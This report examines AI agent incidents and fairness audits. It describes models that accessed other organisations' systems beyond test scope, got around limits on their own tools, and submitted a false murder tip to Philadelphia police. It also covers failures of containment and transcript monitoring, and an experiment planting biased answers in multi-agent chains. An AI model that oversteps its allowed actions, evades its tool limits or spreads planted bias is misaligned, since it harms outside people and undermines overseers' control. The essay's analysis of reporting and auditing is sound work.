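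But this is a reason to be lenient only about what happens inside the test. The break-in at Hugging Face happened outside it, and the company suffered the same break-in whether or not the model was for sale. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy piece, also points out that companies often use their most capable models internally for months before release. No federal framework requires an independent assessment of the risks.

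California's SB 53 already requires large developers to submit assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models to the state every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Requiring incident reports on internal use as well would be consistent with that rule.

A better boundary might be whether a system has affected anyone outside the company, or could if its containment failed. The second part is necessary because OpenAI mistakenly believed its test environment was isolated. Anthropic made a similar mistake in security tests built by an outside partner, and found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the environment was online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*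 (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the partner.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also runs such tests, and in August it reported on its tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic trained the model, but the institute deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. A rule that placed every duty on the developer would not cover the institute's decision to allow that access.

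### A false tip to the police

On 18 July an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages had a form for tips. The model claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

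The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. That was almost 12 weeks after the event. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

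Anthropic published the case two days later, along with others from its tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data and got around limits on their own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and much less serious than the earlier security incidents. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and stopped giving its internal evaluations live internet access until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

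Responsibility split among many parties can't explain the delay in Philadelphia. Anthropic had made the model, written the instructions and run the test, so it was the developer, the deployer and the user at once. It also had the records, but it seems nobody looked at them in time.

Finding incidents is hard at this scale, though. Anthropic's first search for security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed a fourth, from January, because the company had overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering records for an outside review by METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and software flagged 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this wider search found no other incidents as serious as the four. The outside review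 was useful even before METR read anything, because preparing for it exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search.

An identifier might have shortened the delay in Philadelphia, since a website could reject a tip with an AI label or forward it to the company responsible. But this website had already filtered the tip out as spam, so an identifier would have helped only if the police had a system for reading it.

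Anthropic didn't name most of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both are good reasons, but without the names the public can't check whether the effects were minimal. Each agency can judge its own case, but only Anthropic and perhaps the White House can see all of them.

### Existing rules or new ones

People can already sue the companies behind an AI agent, though not the agent itself. Under the theory that let Mobley's case against Workday proceed, the company that built the hospital's agent might share an employer's liability. Hugging Face could try to sue OpenAI for negligence, and the alert of 27 June would be useful evidence. Developers, builders and customers can divide the cost by contract. On this view, a special law for agents would mostly let courts do what they already can, and it might be out of date before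 it took effect.

Voluntary disclosure also worked better in July than a sceptic might have predicted. OpenAI had no legal duty to publish its failures or let outsiders read over a thousand transcripts, but it did both.

However, a lawsuit requires a victim who knows what happened, can show a loss and can afford a lawyer. The Philadelphia police suffered no obvious loss, and Priya may never find out why she wasn't promoted. American anti-hacking law mostly punishes intentional access, and it is hard to say whose intention 700 agents carried out. Liability is also of little use for near misses, because they cause no damage.

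Existing audit rules have a similar weakness, because a customer can connect a new tool or write a careless instruction after the audit. Embedded evaluators can see more of what happens inside a developer, but they don't monitor an agent once a customer, such as a hospital, is using it.

Supporters of new rules therefore want better ways to learn about incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for incident tracking systems and independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Staufer and colleagues think the gaps in their index suggest that voluntary reporting isn't enough. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, and these laws include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).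 They don't cover a small company that builds a recruiting agent on somebody else's model.

Existing law can probably settle who should pay once everyone knows what an agent did. There is a stronger case for new rules that help people find out what it did. These rules could require companies that run agents to keep logs the agents can't alter, label messages the agents send to strangers, and report serious near misses, including those in tests. After a major incident, a public body could choose the questions so that investigators can examine the company's decisions as well as its software.

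The reporting deadline may be the hardest part to get right. Under SB 53 it runs from when a company discovers an incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs has less to report. A rule for agents would also need to set how often someone must check the logs.

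## Can an AI agent's fairness be audited part by part?

A recruiting agent might use one supplier's model to screen applications and another's to assess written interviews. Suppose 2,000 people apply from each of two groups, and an auditor checks each stage separately.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the screening | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 850 of 2,000 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
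| Pass the interview | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 289 of 850 (34%) | 0.85 |
| Whole process | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 289 of 2,000 (14.45%) | 0.72 |

Both stages pass the four-fifths threshold with a ratio of 0.85, but the ratios multiply, so the whole process fails at about 0.72. Each supplier could still truthfully publish a passing result. The gap grows with every stage that disadvantages the same group, and after five stages at 0.85 the ratio would be 0.44.

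Disparities at two stages can also cancel out. If the screening passes 50% of group A and 35% of group B, and the interview passes 40% of group A and 56% of group B, the ratio between the lower and higher pass rates is about 0.7 at each stage. But the gaps run in opposite directions, so the whole process selects 20% of group A and 19.6% of group B. An auditor who checked only the individual stages would fail a process with almost equal results. Still, good candidates from group B who never got an interview could complain.

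### When fair parts make a fair whole

Researchers studied this problem before anyone built recruiting agents from language models. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) examines the share of qualified people in each group who pass each stage of hiring. It shows that the ratios of these shares between groups multiply across stages if every stage judges people by the same final standard, whether they can do the job. An auditor could then check the stages separately and calculate the result for the whole process.

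The stages often have different standards, so each can be fair by its own standard while the overall result is unequal. Say 100 people in each group could do the job, but only 90 of them in group A and 60 in group B have a good résumé, because fewer people in group B had help writing one. A screening tool that passes every good résumé treats the groups equally by its own standard. If the interviewer then hires every capable person who gets through, the interview is fair too. Yet 90% of the capable people in group A get the job, compared with 60% in group B.

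Parts can also interfere with each other by competing. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, use the example of online advertising. In a version with invented numbers, a website has room for one advertisement, and an employer has a 50% chance of bidding to show a job to each of two equally qualified people. A household goods shop bids for the first person, a new parent, 60% of the time and for the second 20% of the time, and it always outbids the employer. The parent therefore sees the job 20% of the time (40% × 50%), and the other person sees it 40% of the time (80% × 50%). Each advertiser may be fair for its own purpose, but the parent is half as likely to see the job.

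Dwork and Ilvento propose a remedy that leaves both advertisers' systems unchanged. The website picks one advertiser at random before either considers the person. If each advertiser has an even chance, both people see the job 25% of the time, though the ad space will sometimes stay empty. So fair parts can make a fair system if somebody designs how they fit together. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that nobody can safely call a system fair or unfair from tests of its parts without knowing how those parts fit together.

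The worst cases arise when one stage changes whom a person is competing with. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) describes a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Two equally able people might have the same chance of being hired, but the one who joins an exceptionally strong team will probably never be promoted. In processes like this, even two stages can produce any degree of unfairness, and a naive audit won't find it.

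### Agents that discuss a decision

Language-model agents can also read each other's answers and revise their own. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes groups of agents more biased than their members. The researchers, most of whom work for a Visa subsidiary, used two standard datasets and had the agents predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a bank customer was a high credit risk.

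They built 20 groups of three different models from a pool of ten. In one format, the agents saw all the previous answers and took turns refining them. In the other, each agent drafted an answer alone before seeing the others' drafts. The discussion stopped when all three agreed or after five rounds. The table shows the gap in accuracy between men and women for three of the groups on the income task, in percentage points.

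| Models in the group | Each model alone | Refining in turn | Drafting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The first group was more biased than any of its members, and the second was less biased than any of its own. Compared with a single model, discussion reduced the accuracy gap by a median of about 3% on the income task and 8% on the credit task. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% on the income task and 45% on the credit task.

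Madigan and colleagues say that this bias can't be traced to individual agents, so auditors must evaluate the group as a whole. Their results support that advice better than the claim about tracing. The members' scores didn't predict the group's score, but the researchers didn't change one agent at a time to see the effect. Some of the differences are also small. With 488 people in the income test, ten or fewer changed decisions could move the gap by two points. In the published examples, models had to give reasons in a discussion but were told not to when working alone, so some of the effect may come from writing out reasons.

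### Planting a biased answer

Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, did change one agent at a time. They connected five copies of the same model in five layouts:

- In a **chain**, each agent sees only the answer of the one before it, and the last agent decides.
- A **cycle** is a chain whose last agent reports back to the first, which decides.
- In a **star**, a central agent consults four others and then decides.
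- In a **mesh**, each agent sees three others' answers, and the majority decides.
- In a **fully connected** group, everyone sees everyone's answers, and the majority decides.

The agents predicted income, reoffending (from the COMPAS data) or readmission to hospital for 1,000 people per dataset. The researchers ran each group of agents once normally and once with some agents' answers replaced. The replacement was always "true" for a man and "false" for a woman, with a crudely sexist justification. The researchers counted how many of the agents' later decisions and how many final decisions differed between the two runs, and checked whether the changes followed the planted bias.

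The table shows the share of later decisions that changed for one small model, Qwen3-8B. The chain figures are for the most damaging position.

| Task | Chain, one answer replaced | Fully connected, four first-round answers replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 15% | 10% |
| Reoffending | 41% | 15% |
| Readmission | 44% | 12% |

The effect on fairness was also larger in chains. One measure was the gap between men and women in the share of true cases (such as people who earned over $50,000) that the group identified. One planted answer in a chain widened this gap by up to 70 percentage points. The largest increase in the fully connected group was 25 points, with four planted answers. In a star, whether the central agent gave a planted answer mattered much more than how many outer agents did.

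This result is worrying for hiring because Chataigner and colleagues cite a résumé-screening design in which four agents work in sequence. But the two setups differed in more than layout. An agent in a chain receives only one other agent's opinion, so if that opinion is biased, the agent has no others to compare it with, while the fully connected agents had other opinions and a vote.

Overall fairness figures can hide much of the damage. Suppose a tool advances 70 of 100 qualified men and 70 of 100 qualified women. After somebody plants a biased answer, ten people in each group lose their place and ten others gain one. The tool still advances 70 from each group, so the gap is still zero, but 40 of the 200 decisions have changed. Similarly, the fairness score of another model, Gemma-4-12B, barely moved in a chain of agents, although a planted answer just before the final agent reversed up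 to 20% of the final decisions.

Reading the agents' explanations isn't a reliable check either. Some agents explicitly rejected the sexist reasoning and reversed their decision anyway. They said a woman's education or investment income wasn't enough evidence of high earnings, although they had accepted the same evidence before.

An auditor also has to know how much a model's answers vary on their own. On the readmission task, some models gave different answers up to 39% of the time even when nobody had planted anything.

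The experiment differs greatly from real hiring. All five agents had the same job and information, whereas a real chain would divide the work. The datasets are old, the models are small, and a real bias would seldom be so blatant. Other research has similar gaps. Yang-Smith, de Souza Santos and Abdellatif (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering*, reviewed 18 studies and found inconsistent measures, simplified settings and few well-tested remedies. Seven of the studies examined gender, but only three examined disability.

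### Agents that buy and bargain

A personal agent that shops or negotiates raises a different problem, because it acts for one person and other people may have better agents. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes between having an agent at all, having a good one and having many.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, each with a $100 budget. The company ran the market four times. In two runs, it randomly assigned each person either Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

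People hardly noticed the difference, and rated the deals made by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. The participants were volunteers from one company trading cheap goods, and newer models have since replaced both Opus and Haiku versions. But because the models were randomly assigned, the experiment is good evidence that the model caused the difference. It also suggests that auditors shouldn't wait for complaints.

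Weaker models have done worse in simulations too. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more and sellers with weaker agents earned up to 14% less. Some weak agents also broke their users' spending limits, most often when the budget was low. Those models are now very old, but *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) still found a gap in simulated supply-chain deals. Flagship models fell about 1 percentage point short of the most efficient outcome, compared with 9 points for the weakest tier.

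The person giving the instructions can matter as well. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), participants wrote a strategy for an agent to follow when haggling over a used car. Everyone had the same goal, but Imas and colleagues found that participants' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation in results, even though the agents didn't know them. Better models made little difference. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, the model mattered and telling an agent to bargain hard didn't. One possible reason is that Anthropic's employees gave a short interview, while participants in the car study wrote detailed strategies and could test them first. An audit of the model alone would have missed the link Imas and colleagues found between personal characteristics and results.

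An audit of the model alone could also miss what the agent does with personal information. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 models the same requests for flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes on behalf of invented users. The agents could look up a user's profile or read their emails. Eight of the 13 recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Some models did this even when the user had asked for the cheapest option. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance.

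Hiding users' financial details nearly eliminated the gap for flights. But hiding their employment details made GPT-5.5's insurance gap 40% larger, because the model relied more on the remaining clues. Such gaps could hurt either group, since wealthy users may overpay and poorer users may be steered to insurance that covers less.

*Private Again* (2026) argues that agents could reduce discrimination by sellers, who can't steer products away from a group if they don't know who is buying. This may be right about race or age when an agent reveals nothing, but it is less convincing about wealth. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a shopping agent a description of a customer, such as a consultant who travels a lot, without naming a budget. Another model then read the agent's conversation with a seller and estimated the most the customer would pay for headphones. On average,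 its estimates rose by a dollar for every extra dollar the customer was meant to be willing to pay. Removing every personal detail from the conversation hardly changed this, because the agent's questions and choices still revealed how much the customer would spend.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two proposed remedies: a basic agent for everyone, and rules that match agents with others of similar ability. It also points out that agents could help people against online platforms, which already have great power over their users. So the bargains agents make should be compared with the unequal ones people make now.

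### The five traps and general-purpose agents

Selbst and colleagues' 2019 paper discusses tools that score people, not agents like these. Applying its five traps to agents extends their argument, but most of the traps fit well.

The portability trap is the most serious. An agent that both books flights and ranks job applicants has no single context in which anyone could declare it fair, and the same is true of the general-purpose language models that Anthis and colleagues discussed. A developer can claim that an agent is fair for one use with stated tools and instructions, such as ranking accountants for a particular hospital. Even that claim may not last, because *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents' choices varied between models and changed with upgrades.

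Testing a shopping model without the user's inbox would fall into the framing trap, because the inbox contains the clues to the user's wealth. The formalism trap is to assume that equal recommendations are fair. Two people who ask for insurance may need different cover, and shopping has no single right answer to compare recommendations against.

Blocking employment details made the gap worse, which looks like a ripple effect, except that the software adapted rather than the people. Sellers may adapt too, by learning to infer customers' budgets from their agents' behaviour. To avoid the solutionism trap, a designer would ask whether the job needs an agent at all. Fixed prices give no advantage to better hagglers, and an agent can find a cheap flight without reading anyone's email.

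### What to test and what to record

The best argument for auditing parts is that it takes less work. Madigan and colleagues' ten models could form 120 groups of three, and each group could hold its discussion in either of two formats. Testing ten models is much easier than testing those 240 combinations, and one supplier's test can serve all its customers. A bad result also identifies a company that can fix the problem, whereas suppliers can blame each other when only the whole process fails.

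*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) explains that part-by-part audits would be more useful if definitions of fairness worked like some definitions in privacy research, where the guarantees for separate parts combine into a weaker but known guarantee for the whole. Most definitions of fairness don't work this way. Until better ones exist, if one part passes an audit, auditors still learn little about whether the whole process an applicant goes through is fair.

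Auditing the whole agent measures that process directly, but it may be expensive, can hide changes that cancel out, and doesn't show where a gap started. It makes sense to test the parts to find faults and the whole to decide whether the agent is acceptable for a stated use. Whoever assembles the agent would be responsible for the whole. To connect the two kinds of test, an auditor would need records like these.

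| Record | What the auditor could learn |
|---|---|
| The use, model versions, instructions, tools and layout | Which system the finding covers, and when to repeat the test |
| How many people from each group enter and leave each stage | The ratio for each stage and for the whole process |
| Each agent's answer before and after it sees the others' | Whether a bias began with one agent or spread from another |
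| Repeated runs, with and without a planted answer | Which positions are vulnerable, after allowing for ordinary variation |
| For a personal agent, what it knew about the user and the deal it made | Whether people who made the same request got different terms |

The last record would be very sensitive, but auditors could get much of the same information from invented users, as Priyanshu and colleagues did. The second record takes little effort to keep, and it would have exposed the problem in the two-stage hiring example. The employer could then require a ratio of at least 0.9 from each supplier to keep the whole process at 0.81 or above. If the employer later added a third stage with a ratio of 0.9, the overall ratio could fall to 0.73, so it would have to set a stricter target for the suppliers.
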